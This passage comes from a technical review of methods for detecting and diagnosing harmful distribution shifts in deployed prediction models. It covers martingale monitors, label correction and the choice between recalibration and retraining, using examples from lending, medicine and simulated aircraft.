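The method performed well on artificial shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained models on four tabular datasets after removing most of the records from one part of the population, then gradually brought those records back in production. Over more than 7,000 shifts, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These shifts suit the method because the errors are concentrated in groups that a single feature identifies.

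Natural shifts were harder to detect. On US census data, the researchers trained a model on each state's 2014 data to predict income, then tested it on other states and on years up to 2018. The monitor caught 48% of harmful shifts, with about 2% false alarms. They counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may not have mattered much. These results come from the more sensitive of their two tests, which tracks only high-error cases that the estimator flags. The other test covers all high-error cases, but it had much less power and detected none of the shifts in one dataset.

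Amoukou and colleagues also compared their monitor with Detectron, which trains a classifier to agree with the deployed model on old data and disagree with it on new data. If the classifier can disagree a lot on the new data, Detectron signals a shift. On health-survey data with about 8,600 production cases, Detectron caught 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their own monitor caught 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false. Under the cost rule from the previous section, a Detectron alarm in this benchmark would justify an action only if the loss it prevents is at least 2.5 times its cost. For an alarm from their monitor, the loss would need to be only slightly more than the cost. Both thresholds depend on how common harmful shifts are in the benchmark.

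### Correcting model-made labels with a few true ones

An operator who can afford a few true labels doesn't have to trust an error estimator. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to label a large number of cases and a small random sample of true labels to correct its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

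risk ≈ (loss on unlabelled cases, by model-made labels) + (true loss − loss by model-made labels, on labelled cases)

Suppose the labelling model's labels differ from the deployed model's predictions on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 cases with true labels, they differ on 13%, but the deployed model is wrong on 18%. The model-made labels understate the error rate there by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 5 points = 17%.

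The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the labelling model is, provided the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. A good labelling model also makes the estimate less noisy, because the model's mistakes vary less from sample to sample than the losses do. The monitor then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm condition to the new estimate and keeps their guarantee against false alarms.

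Zhang and colleagues tested this with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In one experiment, they added increasing noise to the photographs that an image classifier received. The running risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A label-free monitor, originally built for models that adapt during use, raised no alarm during the period tested.

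In another experiment, a small language model began to receive questions it could not answer correctly. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

The gains are modest. In the image experiment, the operator would have collected about 760 true labels before the alarm instead of 800. Zhang and colleagues allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would have delayed both monitors' alarms.

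The quality of the labelling model made more difference. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five language models as the labeller and at step 450 with the strongest. These figures come from an adaptive version that gives the model-made labels less weight when they have recently been unreliable. Without that adjustment, a bad labelling model can make the monitor slower than one that ignores unlabelled cases. This can happen because the corrected estimate has a wider range than an ordinary loss, from −1 to 2 at full weight, and the confidence bound has to allow for it.

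The guarantee also depends on a steady supply of true labels. Zhang and colleagues tried a version for labels that arrive only every k-th step, but between labels it uses a label-free bound, which reintroduces an assumption about false flags that the operator can't check at the time.

### Why delayed labels describe the past

Even a tight bound can be out of date. If labels take d steps to arrive, the newest case that an operator can score is d steps old. The algorithm that Lamaakal and colleagues use allows for this by moving its window back. At time t, a window of N cases covers

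t − d − N + 1, …, t − d

In their experiments d was 50 steps, so the guarantee limits the risk in a window that closed 50 steps earlier. Applying it to the present assumes that nothing important has changed since.

For the lender, d is a year, so a bound it calculates this January covers loans made up to last January. If rents rose sharply in the summer, the bound might be 18% while the error rate on current loans is 30%. At 1,000 loans a month, the lender would make about 12,000 loans before it had a full year's outcome on the first affected loan. Early defaults would give an earlier but biased warning.

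Delay also makes it hard to confirm that a response worked. The lender can compare a recalibrated model's predictions for last year's applications with the known outcomes, but this tests the model only on old cases. If the lender also used those outcomes to fit the model, the result will probably be too favourable.

Prediction-powered monitoring has the same problem, because its corrections need true labels from the period it measures. Label-free monitoring uses today's applications, but the lender can't check the method's assumption about false flags until the outcomes arrive a year later. A reassuring risk bound does not contradict a new drift alarm, because every loan used to compute the bound may date from before the shift.

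## Finding the cause of a shift

An operator who knows that a shift is harmful still has to find out what to fix. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave, based partly on how much each has listened recently. If listening falls because people are losing interest, more of them will leave, and the service may need to recalibrate or retrain the model. Recorded listening also falls if the software fails to match listening records to subscribers and fills the gaps with zeros. In that case, the affected subscribers are listening as much as before, and the service needs to repair the matching step.

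Leest and colleagues simulated both cases on real subscription data and tried to estimate the model's F1 score without new labels. F1 is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. One method assumes that the population has changed and gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. The other assumes that only the recorded values have changed, not the outcomes.

| What happened | Error if the method assumes a changed population | Error if it assumes changed records | Error if it assumes no change |
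|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Matching failed | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but assuming that nothing had changed would have worked better when that assumption was wrong or only partly right.

### Checking the data pipeline first

As in the earlier action plan, a broken pipeline is the first cause to rule out, because the check is quick and needs no labels. Leest and colleagues describe six common faults and the records that would reveal them. The table applies their list to the lender.

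| Fault | Record that reveals it | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Share of empty values (the null rate) | A new form makes income optional |
| Failed match between tables | Share of applications without a match | Credit files no longer link to applicants |
| Frozen feature | Age of the data in use | Credit scores stop updating |
| Lagging feed | Delay before new events reach the model | Last week's missed payments are absent |
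| Changed unit or code | Output for the same source value, before and after | Monthly income replaces annual income |
| New pipeline version | Version that processed each application | Half the applications go through new code |

Drift detectors are a poor substitute for these records. If credit scores stop updating, last month's scores will have nearly the same distribution as this month's, so a detector that compares distributions will probably raise no alarm. Null rates fall to zero once the pipeline fills in missing values, so the lender has to measure them before that step. An error code can also be mistaken for real data. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* describes a fault that sets a feature to −1, which is also a valid value. The faulty records later become training data, and the model learns the error.

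Timing is another clue. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the proceedings of a symposium in the Upper Rhine region, associates natural shifts with gradual change. It also describes a software release after which amounts arrive in cents instead of euros. A sudden change by a factor of 12 or 100 strongly suggests a change of units. Suddenness alone is weaker evidence, since an advertising campaign can bring in different applicants overnight.

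No one has reliably estimated how often a broken pipeline causes a drift alarm. Leest and colleagues injected the faults themselves, so their experiments don't measure how often such faults occur. General counts of machine-learning failures don't help much either, because they include outages that never set off a drift alarm and leave out alarms with harmless causes. Still, checking the pipeline can be worthwhile even if it is rarely the cause. If a check costs $50 and finding a fault prevents a $5,000 retraining on bad data, checking every alarm saves money on average when more than 1% of alarms come from a broken pipeline.

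Some confirmed faults can wait. To estimate what a repair is worth, Leest and colleagues reproduce the fault in old cases with known outcomes, reweight those cases to resemble the current population, and compare the model's performance with and without the fault. They tested the method on 12 weeks of the streaming data with five injected faults. In week 6, the matching failure affected many records, but repairing it would have improved performance little, and a change in payment codes did more damage. In week 12, refreshing the frozen listening data would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled.

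### A test martingale as a bet

If the pipeline is sound, the operator can test several explanations at once by betting against each of them. The running total of the gambler in the previous section is a test martingale. It starts at 1, never falls below zero and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected next value equal to its current value:

E[ M(n+1) | M(1), …, M(n) ] = M(n)

As before, well-chosen bets make the total grow if the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the total ever reaches C is at most 1/C. An operator can bet on anything the system records, including inputs, outputs and errors. Seeing which totals grow, and in what order, helps the operator narrow down the cause.

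### A degraded sensor or a new runway

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* on a simulated aircraft that taxis along the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the line and how far it has turned away from it, and a controller steers by these estimates. The researchers introduced one shift by adding more and more noise to the images, to imitate a degraded sensor, and another by moving the aircraft to a wider runway at a different airport.

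One martingale monitored the images and the other monitored the position and heading estimates. The reasoning was that a degraded sensor changes the images but not the aircraft's path, while a new runway changes both. For each martingale, a small neural network compared pairs of samples and guessed which was more recent. If nothing has changed, it can be right only half the time. With S correct guesses out of n, the martingale is

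M(n) = e^S / ((1 + e) / 2)^n

A correct guess multiplies the total by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54, so the bet is fair at 50% accuracy. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% for each monitor. This takes at least 13 correct guesses, and the total grows in the long run only if the network is right more than 62% of the time.

In practice, both monitors eventually raised an alarm for either shift. The estimates come from the images, so enough noise changes them too. The diagnosis therefore depended on which alarm came first.

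| Shift | Average samples until image alarm | Average samples until output alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 15.5 | 26.2 |
| New runway | 22.7 | 16.4 |

The first alarm pointed to the right cause in every trial. That is a good result for a choice between two known causes, but the method cannot report that the cause is something else. When Hindy and colleagues halved the brightness of the images, the image monitor raised its alarm before the output monitor, as it did for sensor noise. An operator with only these two monitors might have replaced a working camera. A third martingale, built to detect brightness, raised the first alarm in 89% of those trials and none for the other two shifts. Designers can add more monitors like this, but only for causes they have thought of.

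The researchers also measured how a correct diagnosis affects the network's accuracy. The matched response was to replace the sensor for noise and to retrain with extra weight on recent samples for a new runway. They compared each matched response with the one meant for the other cause and with generic retraining, which weights all samples equally. The table gives the mean squared error of the network's estimates over 100 trials.

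| Shift | Before | No response | Generic retraining | Mismatched response | Matched response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.17 | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | **0.175** |
| New runway | 0.17 | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | **0.225** |

Matching the response to the cause removed 99% of the added error from sensor noise and 91% of the added error from the new runway. Generic retraining removed about half in each case. Replacing the sensor when the cause was a new runway removed almost none of the error.

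Weighted retraining beat generic retraining in both rows, even for sensor noise, where it was the wrong response. An operator with no diagnosis could have used weighted retraining every time, with an error of 0.428 or 0.225. Compared with that rule, diagnosis helped only when the sensor was at fault. The size of that benefit partly depends on the simulation, where replacing the sensor presumably just removes the added noise from the images.

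In a longer test, the researchers compared their monitors with scheduled maintenance, which applied every response at fixed intervals. Shifts arrived at random, and an aircraft crashed if no response came within 45 steps. The monitored aircraft never crashed, while the aircraft on scheduled maintenance crashed 3.5 to 5.6 times per 1,000 steps on average. Maintenance at twice the rate of the shifts gave a slightly lower average error than monitoring did (0.248 against 0.281), but the aircraft still crashed 3.8 times per 1,000 steps. Since maintenance always included the correct response, the crashes happened because the response came too late, not because the diagnosis was wrong.

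### Changed inputs or a changed relation

The aircraft monitors use no labels, so they can't reliably detect a concept shift. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a pair of tests that can, if labels arrive.

Their main test starts from the size of the model's error on each new case. The p-value is the share of scores, among the old cases and the new one, that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler multiplies the running total by

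1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the total by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6, so a run of unusually large errors makes the total grow.

This is a conformal test martingale, the kind of detector that Podkopaev and Ramdas found could respond to harmful and milder shifts alike. Prinster and colleagues added weights to deal with that problem. Once inputs begin to change, a classifier learns to tell new inputs from old ones, and each old case receives a weight

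w(x) = (density of x among new inputs) / (density of x among old inputs)

Suppose the share of the lender's applicants who are under 25 rises from 10% to 30%. The weighted test then counts each old case from that group three times as much as before, and each other old case 0.78 times as much. If the model has always made larger errors on young applicants, the change in the mix alone may set off the unweighted test. The weighted test allows for that change, so it should raise an alarm only if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or the weights are wrong. The weights are likely to be wrong when new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, because there are no old cases in that range to weight.

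A second martingale, which looks only at inputs, decides when the weighting should start and also helps with the diagnosis.

| Input test | Weighted test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No detected shift |
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which the weights handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs outside the training range |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis in the third row is the least certain, because two alarms could also mean that the inputs and the relation have changed together, as in a recession, or that the classifier has estimated the weights badly. The diagnosis in the last row depends on a sufficiently sensitive input test, since a covariate shift that the test misses would look like a concept shift.

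On medical spending data with a harmless covariate shift, the unweighted martingale raised an unnecessary alarm and the weighted one did not. The results were similar on photographs with altered brightness, where the weighted test raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes but did when the change was severe and affected 70% of the images.

With false alarms limited to 1%, the weighted martingale took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect concept shift on three datasets, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 537, 603 and 803. The gap was much smaller between versions designed for changes that begin partway through monitoring, with the martingale taking 102, 156 and 143 cases and the test taking 111, 154 and 193. The unweighted martingale was about as fast as the weighted one, so the benefit of the weights is fewer needless alarms.

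Prinster and colleagues simulated a mild covariate shift, an extreme one and a concept shift on the medical data, and the behavior of the two tests matched the predictions in the table. These results are averages over 200 runs, so they do not show how often a single run would lead to the right diagnosis.

The error rate can be unacceptable even when the weighted test raises no alarm. In the example of the young applicants, the lender's average error rises because a larger share of cases come from a group the model handles badly, but the hypothesis being tested is still true. WATCH responds by widening the model's prediction intervals so that they still contain the true value about 90% of the time. A lender that only approves or declines applications does not benefit from wider intervals, so it would still need the risk test from the previous section.

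### Limits of diagnosis without labels

Until labels arrive, some concept shifts can't be distinguished from no shift. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications, and the model predicts a 10% risk of default for applicants with low debt and a 40% risk for those with high debt. The lender would see the same applications and predictions whether nothing had changed since training or rents had risen and 70% of applicants with high debt were going to default.

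| | Applications in both worlds | Model's score in both worlds | Defaults if nothing has changed | Defaults if rents have risen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 800 | 10% | 80 | 80 |
| High debt | 200 | 40% | 80 | 140 |

The applications and scores are identical in both worlds, so any monitor that uses only these will give the same result in each, however sensitive it is.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) showed in *When to Trust a PFN* how large an undetected failure can be. They built a label-free detector for models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, then swapped the labels in ten datasets and left the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the datasets, the detector's ability to tell shifted batches from normal ones, measured by AUROC, stayed within 0.03 of its level with no shift. On one of these, a credit-default dataset, AUROC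 went from 0.57 to 0.56 while accuracy fell by 66 points. The tenth dataset was the exception, and there the sampling procedure had also slightly changed the inputs.

Gradual drift can leave more evidence. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that inputs may pass through intermediate stages even if they end up looking as they did at the start. Frequent comparisons may then track a change that comparing only the first and last windows would miss.

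A martingale can also miss obvious changes in the inputs, because it responds only to the score it bets on. In *Conformal Blindness* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry constructed a very large shift that left the p-values perfectly uniform. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), he selected images of handwritten letters whose scores matched those of handwritten digits, and the martingale could not detect the switch from digits to letters. He designed these cases to defeat the test, so they do not show how often it misses natural shifts. A martingale with a different score could detect the constructed shifts, which is a reason to run more than one.

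A clear change in the inputs may fit several causes. Suppose the share of applicants with high debt rises from 20% to 30%. If the risk at each debt level is unchanged, the default rate will rise from 16% to 19%, and the model's scores are still correct. But if this is a label shift, in which defaulters and repayers each have the same mix of debts as before, the default rate must have risen to 44%. The true risk is then 31% for low debt and 73% for high debt, and the lender urgently needs to recalibrate.

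*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy on unlabelled data without an assumption about the kind of shift. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) explains that a monitor can detect label shift from a model's predictions if the distribution of features within each outcome is stable. If instead the risk for given features is stable, a monitor can look for movement into groups where the model performs badly. Lending fits the label-shift assumption poorly, so the lender has some reason to expect a default rate nearer 19% than 44%, but that reason comes from knowledge of lending, not from the applications.

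The lender could distinguish the two explanations with labels for a random sample of 50 cases. If it chose label shift whenever more than 15 were defaults, it would be wrong less than 5% of the time under either explanation. This takes far fewer labels than the hundreds needed to certify a risk limit, because the two default rates are very different. The lender would still have to wait for the labels.

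## Recalibration and other updates to the model

Once the lender has ruled out a broken feed and has outcomes for some recent loans, it can decide how much of the model to change. A larger change can correct more kinds of error but needs more data. Much of the evidence on this choice comes from medicine, where hospitals may rely on a risk model for years while patients and treatments change.

### The ladder of updates

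Many clinical risk models use logistic regression. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results to get the log-odds of the outcome, and converts the log-odds to a probability:

LP = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_q x_q

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−LP))

LP stands for linear predictor, b₀ is the intercept and q is the number of features. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, set out a series of updates that re-estimate more and more of the model. They wrote it for models with three or more possible outcomes. With two outcomes, it simplifies to this:

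| Update | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | LP | 0 | Nothing |
| New intercept | α + LP | 1 | Risks that are too low or too high overall |
| New intercept and slope | α + β × LP | 2 | Also risks that are too extreme or too moderate |
| Full refit | α + β₁x₁ + … + β_q x_q | q + 1 | Also the weight of each feature, and so the ranking |

A new intercept, with or without a new slope, is a form of recalibration. A full refit is retraining.

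Suppose the lender has 1,000 recent loans with known outcomes. The model predicted 150 defaults, but there were 240. To correct the intercept, the lender finds the α that raises the predicted total to 240. This α is also the maximum-likelihood estimate. Here it is about 0.69, which doubles each borrower's predicted odds of default.

| Loans | Old score | Defaults predicted | New score | Defaults predicted |
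|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 25 | 9.5% | 48 |
| 300 | 15% | 45 | 26.1% | 78 |
| 200 | 40% | 80 | 57.1% | 114 |
| **1,000** | **15%** | **150** | **24%** | **240** |

If the old default rate was 15%, the earlier correction for label shift would have used a factor of 1.79 and predicted only 224 defaults. That correction assumes that the mix of applicants has changed along with the default rate. Fitting α to recent outcomes doesn't require this assumption.

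Even a single number takes some data to estimate. With 1,000 outcomes, a 95% confidence interval for the factor runs from about 1.7 to 2.3. With 100 outcomes in the same proportions, it runs from 1.2 to 3.3, so the lender would know that risks had risen but not by how much.

The slope β corrects predictions that are too spread out or too close together. If α is 0 and β is 0.5, a 5% score becomes 19% and a 95% score becomes 81%. An overfitted model often needs a slope below 1 because its predictions are too extreme.

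With two outcomes, neither correction changes the order of the applicants, as long as β is positive. Suppose higher rents have made debt a stronger sign of default. An applicant with high debt and a long credit history may now be riskier than one with low debt and a short history, but the old model ranks them the other way round. Correcting their order requires new coefficients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that recalibration can change the ranking when a model has three or more outcomes.

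There is some evidence that calibration tends to fail first. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four unmodified AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. Calibration drifted in all four, often before discrimination measurably declined. But the decline was more strongly associated with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the patients. If a hospital recalibrates a model to compensate for missing data, the correction will be wrong once engineers restore the data.

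### Closed testing

A full refit can correct everything that recalibration can, but when few outcomes have been observed, it partly fits noise in the sample. The closed testing procedure is used to find the smallest update that fits the recent data about as well as a full refit. Vergouwe and colleagues devised it for models with two possible outcomes, and Van Calster and colleagues extended it to models with more.

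It measures fit by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the outcomes that occurred. Each step takes the difference in log-likelihood between the full refit and a simpler version and doubles it. If the result is below a limit, chance could explain the refit's advantage, and the procedure stops at the simpler version. For a model with ten features and a 5% significance level, the steps are:

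| Version compared with the full refit | Extra numbers in the refit | Limit | If the result is below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 11 | 19.7 | Keep the old model |
| New intercept | 10 | 18.3 | Adopt the new intercept |
| New intercept and slope | 9 | 16.9 | Adopt both; otherwise refit |

Suppose the log-likelihood is −520 for the old model, −505 with a new intercept and −498 after a full refit. Each of the first two models is tested by doubling the difference between its log-likelihood and that of the full refit. For the old model this gives 2 × 22 = 44, which is over the limit, so the procedure continues. For the new intercept it gives 2 × 7 = 14, below the limit of 18.3, so the lender changes only the intercept.

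If the old model is still right, the procedure will change it only about 5% of the time, because it allows an update only when the old model fails the first comparison. The same rule can make it miss simple problems. Suppose all risks have risen slightly, and a new intercept alone would improve the fit by 8 on the doubled scale. In a separate test, that would be strong evidence, since chance produces such an improvement only about once in 200 times. But the first comparison uses the full refit, whose ten other coefficients add about 10 by chance. The total of 18 is below the cutoff of 19.7, so the procedure keeps the old model.

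The choice can also be unstable. Al-Farra, de Mol and colleagues (2021), in *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI*, applied closed testing to two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure, using data from 6,177 Dutch patients, of whom 280 died. The FRANCE-2 model predicted a death rate of 7.4% when the true rate was 4.5%, and closed testing selected a new intercept. For the ACC-TAVI model, it selected a full refit. The researchers then repeated the test on 1,000 random resamples of the same patients. It selected a refit for ACC-TAVI in 958 of them, but for FRANCE-2 it selected a new intercept in only 339 and a refit in 628. Resampling includes some patients more than once, which exaggerates the evidence for complex updates, so these counts probably overstate the instability. Even so, the choice for FRANCE-2 was close, despite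 a sample larger than many hospitals could collect.

### Repeated updates for lung transplants

In the United States, a score that helps allocate donor lungs includes a model of survival in the first year after a transplant. Officials revised the score only twice in its first decade or so, in 2010 and 2015. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) examined what more frequent updates would have done.

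The study fitted a logistic model to 2,853 patients who had transplants between 2007 and 2009, of whom 17.8% died within a year. It then updated the model on each quarter's patients from 2010 to 2015 and tested it on the next quarter's. This later period had 10,948 transplants and a death rate of 13.2%, with an average of about 456 patients and 60 deaths per quarter.

The table shows the results when each update used only the latest quarter. The calibration slope is the β that would best correct a strategy's predictions, so 1 is ideal and a value near 0 means the predictions are much too extreme.

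| Strategy | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC | Calibration slope | Updates made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 12 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 24 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 24 |
| Full refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 24 |

Refitting the model every quarter gave the same Brier score as never updating it, and worse discrimination. Closed testing did little better. A new intercept raised AUROC very slightly. That gain must come from comparisons between patients in different quarters, because a new intercept cannot change the ranking within a quarter.

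Schnellinger and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the amount of data. A refit estimates 15 numbers, while recalibration estimates only one or two. Each quarter supplied about four deaths per number in the refit. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, so the data from those quarters contained no information about the coefficient for that rise.

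Closed testing should protect against this problem, but small samples still affected it. It made no update in 12 of the 24 quarters, and may have kept an outdated model because it lacked the power to detect a change. When it did update, it chose a full refit five times, each based on a single quarter of data. Each update started from the current model, so a bad refit stayed in use until another update replaced it.

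Refitting came closer to recalibration when it used more data. When each quarterly update used the latest two years of patients, both had a Brier score of 0.113, and the AUROC was 0.602 for refitting and 0.608 for a new intercept. The researchers also tried updating every two, four and eight quarters. Closed testing never had a better Brier score than either form of recalibration, whatever the interval or amount of data. The order was less consistent on some other measures. For example, with two years of data, refitting did slightly better than a new intercept on the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, which compares predicted and observed deaths across groups of patients.

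The kind of change in the study also favours recalibration. Death rates fell, which a new intercept can correct, and the old model still ranked patients about as well as any of the new ones. Schnellinger and colleagues warn that the result might not hold where the features change more. The timing is also unrealistic, because they updated the model with one quarter's one-year outcomes and tested it on patients from the next quarter. A hospital would have had to wait another year for the outcomes used in the update.

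Closed testing led to half as many updates as the fixed schedules. These scores don't reflect that advantage, which matters if each new version needs approval and staff training. Recalibration needs only past predictions and outcomes, so hospitals can pool data for it without sharing full patient records.

Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, using simulations of models that predict survival time. Adjusting only the baseline risk worked well when samples were small and the overall death rate was changing, while refitting made the estimated effects of features jump from one period to the next. Recalibration could not use a new feature, such as whether a patient had received a vaccine that did not exist when the model was built.

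They also tested a compromise, Bayesian updating, which starts from the previous coefficients and adjusts them using new data. A forgetting factor controls how far the coefficients can move. Bayesian updating performed well in most of the simulations, including those with a new treatment. But when they used British health records to predict deaths from COVID-19, no method was best on every measure.

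### Selective updates on 1.35 million loans

A response policy can combine these updates and choose among them as conditions change. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested such a policy on 1,347,681 LendingClub loans issued from June 2007 to December 2018, about 20% of which defaulted. They trained a ten-feature gradient-boosting model on loans issued before 2010 and tested it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018.

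Each year they measured AUROC and the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and actual default rates across bins of predicted risk. They wanted both measures to stay steady as well as good, so they defined volatility as the average change from one year to the next:

V = (1/8) × sum over 2011 to 2018 of ( |change in AUROC| + |change in ECE| )

One group of researchers set the cost of a recalibration at 1 unit, a retraining at 5 and both together at 6. Lamaakal and colleagues set the cost of retraining at 60 times that of recalibration, so there is no agreed ratio.

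The policy compares each year's loans with those of recent years, typically the last three. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for numerical features and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of proportions differ, for categories such as the purpose of a loan. The drift score is the average of the two. Two thresholds divide the score into low, moderate and severe drift, and two others define when calibration or discrimination has failed.

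| Drift | Model's performance | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Do nothing |
| Moderate | Calibration acceptable | Do nothing |
| Moderate | Calibration failed | Recalibrate |
| Severe | Neither measure failed | Retrain |
| Severe | Either measure failed | Retrain, then recalibrate |

Rahman and Tabassum compared this selective policy with never updating, recalibrating every year, and retraining every year on the previous three years of loans. They recalibrated with isotonic regression, which is more flexible than fitting a new intercept and slope because it can fit any curve that never decreases.

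| Policy | Average AUROC | Average ECE | Average Brier score | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate yearly | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain yearly | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Selective | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

The selective policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. It achieved about 62% of the AUROC gain from yearly retraining at 27% of the cost, and had the lowest volatility. However, its average calibration error was higher than with yearly recalibration, which also cost less.

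The cost of 12 is also puzzling, because one retraining and two recalibrations add up to 7. The extra 5 may be for the initial training, which the researchers did not count for the policy that never updates. A total of 7 would make the selective policy look even better.

Yearly recalibration reduced the average calibration error but was the least steady policy. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that a flexible curve fitted to a small amount of data also fits the noise. That could explain the unsteadiness in the early years, but the yearly groups average about 150,000 loans, so delay may matter more. Each correction is fitted to one year's loans and applied to the next year's. If the default rate goes from 15% to 23% and back to 15%, the model predicts too little risk in the year of the rise and too much in the year after. The transplant study had less of this problem, perhaps because deaths declined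 fairly steadily and each correction was at most one quarter behind.

The claim that selective updating is steadier than yearly retraining is weak, because Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested the policy. They took candidate drift thresholds from the gaps between the nine observed drift scores, which gave 23 distinct policies, and looked for low volatility within a cost limit of 15. The best of 23 policies will look good on the data used to select it, even if it would do no better in other years.

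A similar policy with one fewer recalibration shows how much this selection mattered. Its reported cost was 11, and its volatility was 0.035, higher than with no updates at all. The extra recalibration made the model steadier but less accurate, raising the average calibration error from 0.026 to 0.032 and slightly worsening the Brier score. It made no difference to a separate measure that counts only years in which performance got worse. Yearly retraining did best on that measure.

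One problem with minimizing volatility is that a model that is equally bad every year has none, while a successful retraining counts against a policy because it causes a large improvement. A lender might reasonably want stable scores, since it sets its approval rules around them, but it would first want to know how much accuracy it would give up for them.

The study's confidence intervals do not support a ranking either. Rahman and Tabassum resampled the nine years 1,000 times and recalculated volatility. The 95% intervals largely overlap, at 0.026 to 0.069 for the selective policy, 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining and 0.033 to 0.078 for no updates. The measured volatility with no updates, 0.032, is below its interval. Volatility depends on the order of the years, and random resampling puts distant years side by side, which probably makes the changes look larger. Rahman and Tabassum describe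 this check as exploratory.

The rule also has gaps. Rahman and Tabassum write that it acts only when drift coincides with a measurable loss of performance, but under severe drift it retrains the model even if neither discrimination nor calibration has failed. Under low drift it does nothing even if both have failed, which could happen if rents rose and the applications looked the same. Under moderate drift it does nothing if only discrimination has failed. If calibration has failed too, it recalibrates the model, which cannot restore the ranking. A lender could fix these gaps by checking performance first and using the drift score only when outcomes are missing.

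The experiment assumes that the lender knows every loan's outcome by the end of each year. Outcomes on real loans take longer to learn, so the lender would recalibrate on older data and detect a failure later.

The result most likely to hold up seems to be that a few well-timed updates can bring much of the benefit of many, but the cause is uncertain. LendingClub was a young company in 2009, and the first retraining probably gave the model far more loans to learn from, which would have raised AUROC even if there had been no drift. The study also didn't test retraining once on a fixed date, so it can't show whether the drift score helped to choose the right year. Other researchers have tried to forecast whether a retraining will be worth the resources it takes, which is a more direct way to decide whether to retrain.

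### When adaptation without labels stops working

Recalibration and retraining need labels, but test-time adaptation needs only inputs, so it can start as soon as the data change. One method, TENT, adjusts the model after each batch to make its predictions more confident. This can make an image classifier more accurate on noisy photographs, but the model can also become confident in wrong answers. In the worst case, it assigns every input to the same class.

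In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) built a monitor to detect when adaptation is no longer enough and the operator should take the model offline and retrain it. They based it on Podkopaev and Ramdas's test but, because the model keeps changing, calculated the running risk from whichever version was in service at each step.

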